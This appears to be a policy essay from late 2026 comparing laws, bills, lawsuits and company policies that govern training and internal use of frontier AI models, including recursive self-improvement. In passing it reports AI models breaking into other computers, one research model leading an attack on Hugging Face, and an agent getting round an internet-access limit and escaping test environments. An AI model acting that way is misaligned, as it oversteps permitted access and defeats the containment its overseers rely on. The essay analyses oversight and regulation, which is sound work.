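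A law can't simply ban companies from using AI to improve AI, because they have been doing it for years. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) quotes a passage in which Amodei describes a broad range of such uses. At one end, models make the arithmetic on chips more efficient or write code to filter data. At the other, a model builds its successor, which builds the next, "all without any human intervention and understanding". Amodei calls this *full RSI* and thinks it would be dangerous for any company to attempt.

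OpenAI uses similar language about recursive self-improvement (RSI). It wrote in September that "fully autonomous RSI is not happening today" and that nobody should pursue it until it can be done safely, according to Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules*. Logan Kilpatrick of Google said the same month that his company was seeing early signs of RSI. These statements can all be true if the speakers mean different points on the range, and a court would need to know which point a statute refers to.

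A ban on "full" self-improvement would be easy to avoid. A company could have one employee approve each change, even if that person understood none of them. Requiring the employee to understand the changes would close that loophole but create another problem, since researchers don't fully understand the models they build now.

Lawmakers might instead base the rule on the share of research that AI does. Claude "leads" 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February, according to the company's own index, which Tech Trenches cites. But the figure depends on what counts as leading a project and how one divides the work into projects. If a legal duty started at 50%, a company could stay at 49% by assigning nominal human supervisors to more tasks.

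The waiting period is a cleverer solution because it doesn't require anyone to decide how autonomous the research is. An inspector only has to ask whether people used a particular model for a particular kind of work before a certain date. Even so, the law would have to settle several questions:

- When is training finished? A company could put a nearly finished version to work and start the clock later. The wait should therefore cover partly trained versions too.
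- How much more capable must a new model be? If the comparison is with the best model in the industry, a company that is catching up may never have to wait. If it is with the company's own last model, many small steps might each fall below the line.
- What counts as improving capability? A new model might find a bug in the training software, or write a better filter for dangerous data that also happens to raise the next model's scores. Both could pass as safety work.
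- Does the ban cover the model's outputs? Training the next model on text that the new one wrote would help the successor even if no agent ever touched its code.

No wording of the rule will settle every case. Tax law has the same trouble separating business from private spending, and officials manage it with records, examples and the power to reject implausible claims. Applied to AI development, this approach would probably work for honest mistakes and obvious evasion, but less well if only a few people inside the company could understand what the research was for.

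### Too weak, or too kind to large companies

Häggström, who thinks developers should stop altogether, finds the 14-day trial almost absurd. He assumes, generously, that six more generations of models would pass before AI got out of control and that nothing useful happened during each wait. Six waits of 14 days would then total 84 days, and six of the proposed legal waits would total 360 to 540 days. The longer delay is more respectable but still short if nobody knows how to solve the problem. He also objects that Anthropic won't adopt the longer wait unless its rivals have to as well.

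The strength of this criticism depends on how likely catastrophe is, but 14 days is hardly enough for thorough testing in any case. Andrew Yoon of the non-profit CivAI makes a more limited complaint in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. He thinks the proposed laws would let the industry get dangerously close to full self-improvement and wouldn't stop progress from becoming much faster. He is right that the waiting period by itself wouldn't prevent this. The power to block training could do more, but that depends on thresholds nobody has set yet.

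Other critics think the rules would help companies like Anthropic too much. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, argues in Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) that firms with large legal teams would write the rules and shut everyone else out. Tech Trenches adds that a newly listed company that raised about $81 billion can easily afford evaluators and delays, while a challenger would have far less money to meet the same requirements.

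Amodei would exempt smaller companies, but this exemption, like Ball and Ramakrishnan's spending threshold, doesn't help a challenger about to reach the frontier. The waiting period could help such a challenger. American frontier developers are seldom more than a few months apart, and if only models that advance the frontier trigger a wait, the leader waits while the company behind it keeps working. Testing and paperwork are more likely to favour incumbents, because they cost a small company as much as a large one.

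The same effect worries people who think about China, since an American law would not bind developers there. Amodei estimates that American companies are sometimes 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. He would combine the rules with export controls on chips and limits on remote access to data centres. One wait of 60 to 90 days would fit within that lead, but several in a row might not, unless the controls also slowed Chinese developers.

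### Who checks, and what happens when a company fails

A law can easily require written risk assessments, but companies can easily game them. In thezvi, Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic wrote one safety framework to satisfy California's law while keeping another for its own use. He doubts that any specification for a report could stop a determined company from filling it with reassuring text. An auditor can help by checking the claims against the company's records, but only if the law gives the auditor access to those records.

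Amodei's embedded evaluators are meant to provide that access, much as bank supervisors work inside large banks. Experience so far is mixed. METR worked inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October and published an uncomfortable finding about how fast the company's models were improving, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR considered most informative. Mowshowitz thinks even well-meaning companies are not giving evaluators full employee-like access, because they have trade secrets to protect. An official inspector with a legal duty of confidentiality could see more than an invited evaluator can, though the public would have to trust the inspector.

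Le Pogam thinks this trust is the weak point of the plan. He accuses Amodei of writing at length about aligning AI but ignoring the officials who could switch it off. That isn't quite fair, because in June Amodei wanted to let officials block a model only over four named risks and to protect companies from political favouritism, and in November he asked for clear procedures. But neither essay explains what those protections would be, and a power to stop the most valuable projects in the economy would attract political pressure.

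Drafters can also limit a power so tightly that nobody could use it in time. According to Tech Trenches, a draft bill that Anthropic promoted in October would have let only the Commerce Department ask a federal judge to halt a model, and only if it showed an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or of more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. None of the known break-ins of 2026 came close to that threshold. Charlie Bullock of LawAI agrees with much of the November essay, but he argued in a post on X, reproduced by Common Dreams, that people should judge Anthropic by such lobbying rather than by what its chief executive writes.

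A more useful set of penalties would start with milder ones. An inspector who found that a training run wasn't properly isolated could order the company to pause the run and fix the problem. That would leave chips idle but destroy nothing, and the company could resume from the last saved version. Blocking internal use of the model would be a stronger penalty. The company would still have to guard the weights, because the partly trained model still exists after a run stops.

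Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project doubt that case-by-case approval can work, because neither scientists nor regulators can reliably tell how dangerous a model may become. They fear that companies would "continue dangerously but now with a stamp of approval". That fear is reasonable when approval depends on claims about a future model's goals and abilities, but less so when it depends on claims about isolation, logs and access to weights, which inspectors can test. Each approval should therefore state which claims the inspectors tested, and the agency should publish every serious incident involving a model it had approved. If such incidents continued and the agency never refused or delayed anything, people would have good reason to think that its approvals were worthless.

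## Comparing what laws, bills and company policies cover in December 2026

No law binding American or European frontier developers in December 2026 requires them to get permission before training a model. Most of these laws require developers to describe their own precautions and to publish a report when they release a model. Some duties begin before release. Several proposals would go further, but Congress has passed none of them.

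In the table, "describe" means that a developer must say what it does but doesn't have to reach a level of safety set by someone else.

| Instrument and status | Training | Internal use | Release | Use by others | Power to stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, model duties enforceable since August 2026 | Assess and reduce serious risks, at least for models headed for the market | Disputed | Assess and reduce serious risks, keep documents | Separate rules, including bans on some practices | Commission can demand changes, seek a recall and impose fines |
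| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Describe precautions | Describe precautions and send risk summaries to the state | Publish a report | None | Fines only |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Describe precautions | Probably as in California | Publish a report | None | Fines only |
| Illinois's SB 315, audits from January 2028 | Describe precautions, including security for unreleased weights | Describe precautions | Publish a report | None | Fines only |
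| Anthropic's draft federal bill, a private draft | Publish a safety plan | Regular outside review | Publish a report | None | A judge can halt release or use in extreme cases |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, a bill in Congress | Temporary pause, then a ban on superintelligence | Ban on superintelligence | Ban on superintelligence | Ban on superintelligence | The ban itself |
| White House Accord, signed September 2026 | Promised company controls | Promised company controls | Promised company controls | None | None |
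| Anthropic's own policy | Delays it chooses | 14-day trial wait before a new model helps build the next | Its own tests | Bans on accounts that break its rules | Anthropic |
| OpenAI's own policy | Pauses it chooses | Safety review | Safety review | Restrictions on risky requests | OpenAI |

### The EU's duties for models it expects on the market

The AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, puts duties on providers of general-purpose models, and stricter ones if a model is classified as posing *systemic risk*. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, explains that providers have to assess and reduce that risk over the model's whole life, including its development, before it reaches the market. A company that plans to sell such a model in Europe therefore has duties while it is still training it.

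A Code of Practice sets out how companies can comply. Those that sign it promise to continue development only if they find the systemic risks acceptable. This is the closest thing in force to a safety standard for training, although the company makes the first judgement of what is acceptable.

Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) lists the powers that the European Commission gained on 2 August 2026. The Commission can demand documents, examine models, require a company to reduce a risk, and impose a fine of €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could therefore owe €600 million. Under Article 93 of the Act, the Commission can also ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Those three remedies are for a product that customers already have, and it isn't clear how they would apply to a training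 run.

### Whether the AI Act reaches a model nobody releases

Pistillo, of Apollo Research, calls this an open question. It matters because a company can use a model internally long before releasing it. OpenAI's staff had GPT-4 for six months before the public did.

The Act has different rules for models and systems. Its rules on systems apply when a provider sells a system or puts it into service, including for its "own use in the Union". Its rules on general-purpose models apply when the provider places the model on the market, and the definition excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before then. Taken alone, the rules on models seem to exempt a model that stays inside the company.

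Pistillo's best counterargument comes from Recital 97, part of the explanatory text at the front of the Act. If a company builds its own model into its own system and puts that system into service, the model counts as being on the market. Employees usually use models through systems such as coding assistants or research agents, so on this reading the duties begin when the company gives such a system to its staff. A recital can guide a court's interpretation, but it isn't itself a rule.

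The same recital exempts a company's own model if the company uses it only for internal processes that aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. According to the law firm Freshfields, the Commission's guidelines count a model as on the market if its internal use is essential to such a product or service, or affects people's rights in the Union. An unreleased model that engineers use to keep a public chatbot running would probably count as on the market, and one that drafts office memos probably wouldn't. A model that helps to design its successor is harder to classify because the successor isn't a product yet.

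The Act has two further exemptions. Article 2(6) leaves out models and systems that a company specifically develops and uses "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". Pistillo thinks this covers only models built solely for that purpose, so the Act still applies to a general model even if researchers are among its users. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market or goes into service. Pistillo therefore thinks the Act doesn't cover testing until the company starts using the model.

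His reading is plausible and would cover much of what companies run internally. But it leaves a gap, because a company could claim the research exemption for a model it built only to do AI research, and such a model could greatly speed up development of the next one. OpenAI never meant to release the research model that led the attack on Hugging Face. In *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, Andrš (2026) discusses that model and warns companies not to assume that what they keep in-house is out of scope.

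The Act also has geographic limits. In Pistillo's example, a foreign developer runs a research system abroad and sends the results to its staff in Europe. The Act may apply because the staff use those results in the Union. It would be harder to apply to a developer whose European staff never used the results.

### The first European test

The break-ins of summer 2026 made this a practical dispute. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) relays a Euronews report that the Commission's AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information after finding the documents they had volunteered insufficient. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, dates the office's first requests to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August. Either way,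 the office used its new powers within a month of gaining them.

Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic* reports that specialists doubt the Act covers these incidents, because it generally exempts tests before a model reaches the market, except those in real-world conditions. But a Commission official thinks the Act can apply if a model escapes its test environment and affects the EU market. The Commission had not found a breach.

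Under the official's position, if a company ran the same dangerous test twice and the model escaped only the second time, the Act would cover only the second test. That might be enough to punish an escape, but no one would have to show beforehand that the isolation works. Requiring that could prevent the damage.

### What California learns about internal use

SB 53, the California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and deals with internal use more directly. It defines a *catastrophic risk* as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment of a frontier model" will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. The word "storage" extends the definition to models that nobody is running, whose weights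 could still be stolen.

Large developers must publish a framework explaining how they handle such risks, including those from internal use. According to Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation* (2025), they must also send the state's emergency agency a summary of any assessment of the risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they specify.

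This duty applies before release, but it is weak. The agency gets a summary of the company's assessment, so it learns little if the assessment was poor. A company could also start using a model, find that it was unsafe and drop it between two summaries.

When a developer releases a model, it must publish a report on the model's risks, the results of its assessments and the role of any outside evaluators. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) notes that a company already complies if its system card contains this information. The law therefore mostly made compulsory what the leading developers were already doing. GPT-6.1 Astra illustrates a gap in the law. The report is due when a company deploys a model, so no report is required for a model too unreliable to release.

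Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) defend the general approach in *Trust but Verify*. They argue that lawmakers who act too early may entrench bad rules, while those who wait may leave people exposed, and that SB 53 eases this dilemma by producing evidence for later laws. They also think California still has to strengthen independent testing, get enough information about serious incidents, and respond to recursive self-improvement. Several contributors have since joined Anthropic, OpenAI or the California agency that receives the summaries, so they know the subject well but aren't all disinterested. Their case is reasonable as long as someone acts on the evidence.

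### New York's start date and Illinois's audits

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 on the understanding that lawmakers would revise it, because she thought it put broad duties on large models "without adequate specificity". She signed the revision on 27 March 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) says the revision brings the law into line with California's and takes effect on 1 January 2027. JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight* gives 1 July 2027, but the January date is better supported, because Pozza, Scott and White's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) also gives it and the state has told large developers to register by then.

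The law applies to frontier models that companies develop, deploy or operate in New York, so it can cover a model that is only developed there. According to The Paypers, a trade news site, developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish safety frameworks and transparency reports, and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. A new state office will oversee them. A research centre at Binghamton University will evaluate advanced systems independently and help the office review the frameworks. If companies give the centre enough access, its work may prove more useful than their reports.

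Illinois follows the same pattern. Its required framework must cover internal use, cybersecurity and outside evaluation, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) adds that the framework must describe how the developer secures unreleased weights against unauthorised changes or transfer. The developer must review the framework every year and publish any important change, with the reasons for it, within 30 days.

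The Illinois Act requires large developers to undergo an independent audit every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large developer, whichever is later. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) says that neither California nor New York requires this. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, the auditor checks whether the company complies with the Act's framework requirements. This limits the audit, because a company that promises little in its framework could pass more easily than one that promises a lot.

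Lawyers disagree about when the rest of the Illinois law starts. Cooley (2026) gives 1 January 2028 for the whole law. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* gives 1 January 2027, with audits and transparency reports starting a year later, and The Paypers also gives 2027 for the law. McDermott was writing before the governor signed the bill, but its staggered dates would explain why others give 2028. All three sources are consistent with audits starting in 2028.

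The three states' laws also apply a version of marginal risk. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* reports that none of them counts a risk as catastrophic if it comes from information already publicly available in much the same form.

### Deadlines, fines and employees who speak up

California gives companies 15 days to report a critical safety incident. Illinois gives them 72 hours, or 24 hours if someone is at imminent risk of death or serious injury, according to the Illinois Senate Republicans' *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026). If these deadlines start when a company learns of an incident, they don't limit how long it can take to discover one. Anthropic took about seven months to find its January 2026 breach.

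New York and Illinois can each fine a company up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A company with $20 billion in annual revenue makes $3 million in about 80 minutes. The EU's maximum fine, 3% of annual revenue, equals about 11 days of sales. State fines this small will deter companies mainly through embarrassment or the lawsuits that a proven violation might encourage.

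Protecting employees who report problems may do more to catch problems with internal use, because employees are often the only people who can see it. Illinois requires large developers to run an anonymous reporting process, with monthly updates to the person who reported and quarterly summaries for directors. New York's law has no such protection, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's comparison. A few other states have started with narrower laws. Connecticut's, for example, concentrates on internal reporting and whistleblowers, according to Jonathan Tam of the law firm Baker McKenzie.

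### Proposals in Washington

Federal law adds no comparable duties. Tam describes several bipartisan bills that would require audits, incident reports or pre-deployment tests, or would let officials suspend dangerous systems, but none has become law.

Anthropic has circulated its own bill. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes an early draft that would require large developers to test their models, publish safety plans and report major incidents to the Department of Commerce. Evaluators registered with the department would regularly review each developer and its models, and would have 72 hours to report any imminent risk of a kind listed in the bill.

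The power to halt a model is much narrower. The $1 billion and 50-person figures match California's definition of catastrophic risk, which companies there must assess and describe. Anthropic's draft instead makes a risk of that size the minimum for asking a judge to halt a model, and the risk must also come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that has escaped its developer's control. Federal agencies other than Commerce could not suspend a model. The power covers release and use, so it might apply to a model that only employees were running, but Baker Botts mentions nothing that would stop a training run.

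The draft would also override some state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reports. That could remove parts of the only American requirements that now apply before a model's release. Amodei wrote in his November essay that he wanted states to stay largely free to adopt stronger protections, which is hard to reconcile with the draft his company promoted a month earlier.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar propose the opposite. Common Dreams reports that their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, introduced in September, would permanently ban AI that surpasses human intellectual abilities and pause advanced AI development until Congress passes comprehensive rules. It is the only measure in the table that would outlaw training itself. It fits the necessity reading, or a strong default reading if one also doubts that companies will learn to make such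 systems safe in time. To enforce the permanent ban, someone would have to decide when a model still in training had surpassed human abilities, and even much narrower abilities have been hard to measure. The temporary pause would be easier to apply, because officials could tie it to the size of a training run.

President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. The Associated Press, in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026), reports that the accord is voluntary. It covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. The controls and audits could in principle apply to training and internal use, which a release test doesn't cover. But a company that ignored the accord would break no law, so the accord can't fill the gaps in the state laws.

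### Asking a court to halt development

On 12 November 2026, four non-profits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in San Francisco. Neither Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) nor Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026), which covers events up to the day after the filing, reports a ruling in the case.

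The plaintiffs rely on California's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful business practices and lets plaintiffs base a claim on the breach of some other law. Bot Mutiny lists the five practices they object to:

- recursive self-improvement
- trying to build AI that matches or surpasses human intelligence
- deploying advanced AI that could cause a catastrophe
- deploying AI that breaks into other people's computers
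- deploying AI that its developer may be unable to contain

They also argue that the companies are creating a *public nuisance*, a harm to the public's health or to its use of property. National Herald's *AI safety groups sue 5 tech giants* reports that the groups count computer systems as such property and say they have had to divert money and staff from other work. That claim matters because private plaintiffs under this law have to show a loss of their own.

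The hacking claim has the strongest factual support because the companies have admitted break-ins. The defendants may still answer that they were testing the models and hadn't deployed them. The claims about development are harder to win because no statute forbids a company from building a more capable model. The plaintiffs therefore need the nuisance argument to show that doing so is unlawful, and a court would have to accept that future harm is likely enough to justify stopping the work now.

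For that, the complaint relies heavily on statements by the companies' leaders. It quotes Altman's 2015 remark that AI will "most likely lead to the end of the world", which is poor evidence about any model that exists today. A more useful passage cites Anthropic's share prospectus, a document that a company has strong legal reasons to word carefully. The prospectus warns that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover an AI catastrophe. This warning is about how bad a catastrophe could be and doesn't address how likely one is, so it supports the hazard reading better than the default reading.

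State governments have brought narrower cases that also concern development. Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division* reports that Florida asked a judge in September to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight, and that the request is still pending. Eight other states sued OpenAI in October over harm to ChatGPT users. They want penalties and an order barring self-improving models unless OpenAI can ensure they are aligned with human values. Judges could therefore set conditions on training, one company at a time, before legislators do.

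### What companies have done without being told to

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out its safety commitments. Semafor, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), reported that the company had dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, and would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. Nine months later it postponed a training run anyway. The two decisions suggest that a company's written policy is a weak guide to what it will do, whether or not the policy promises a pause. They also show that a pledge offers little protection if the company can withdraw it just when competition makes it hard to keep.

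OpenAI paused training after incidents. According to *Path to Astra*, the company stopped some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks in August and delayed its largest planned run until the 28th. In September it stopped training its most capable models after an agent got round a limit on internet access. A spokesman told reporters that training would resume only with additional safeguards, and it had resumed by November.

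These pauses are evidence that a company will give up some progress for safety. OpenAI also acted faster than any agency could have, because it knew about the problem first and needed nobody's approval. But it paused after things had gone wrong, chose which work to stop, and decided for itself when the safeguards were good enough. Florida had already asked for a court order when the spokesman made his statement, so the September pause may not have been entirely voluntary.

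OpenAI showed restraint at the release stage when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a planned product. A good release rule would have required the same decision, but the decision didn't oblige OpenAI to stop using the model internally.

The Bulgarian news site Actualno points out that both companies kept releasing their most advanced models while they talked about slowing down. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 in November, the same month it announced its delay and went public. It had warned investors that it would have to balance safety against its commercial interests. Both companies answer that they mean to pace the work without halting it. That position is consistent, but it makes it hard for outsiders to tell when the companies have failed to do so.

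AI companies take a legal risk when they agree with each other to limit development. Bot Mutiny mentions a lawsuit, covered by CBS News, which alleges that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business illegally agreed to slow AI development. Whether or not the lawsuit has merit, a company can delay its own training without asking anyone, but it may need government approval to agree on a delay with rivals.

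### Which stages have duties, and of what kind

Developers now have to disclose information at every stage they control, but they must disclose the most at release. California already requires a public report at that stage, and New York and Illinois will. For internal use, California requires developers to send summaries to the state. For training, American laws mostly require companies to publish a framework describing their precautions, and officials may not be told about a particular training run while it is under way. In Europe, the Commission can demand documents about a model's development if the AI Act covers that model.

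Duties to meet a standard are much rarer. The EU requires providers to reduce systemic risk, and for models intended for the European market this duty also applies during training. The American states let each developer decide how safe its models must be. Starting in 2028, Illinois will also have an auditor check that the developer has done what the law requires of its framework. Firms and people who use a model must meet standards under other laws, such as the EU's bans on certain AI practices and the ordinary rules for medicine or banking.

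No rule in force limits how capable a model may become or how far a company may use it to build the next one. No American law described here lets an official stop a training run or order a company to stop using a model internally. The EU's duties may not apply at all to a model that a company builds only for its own research. Toh (2026), in *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI*, argues that safeguards must also cover risky uses "behind closed doors". For now, companies regulate their internal use of models themselves, apart from California's summaries and whatever the EU's courts decide.
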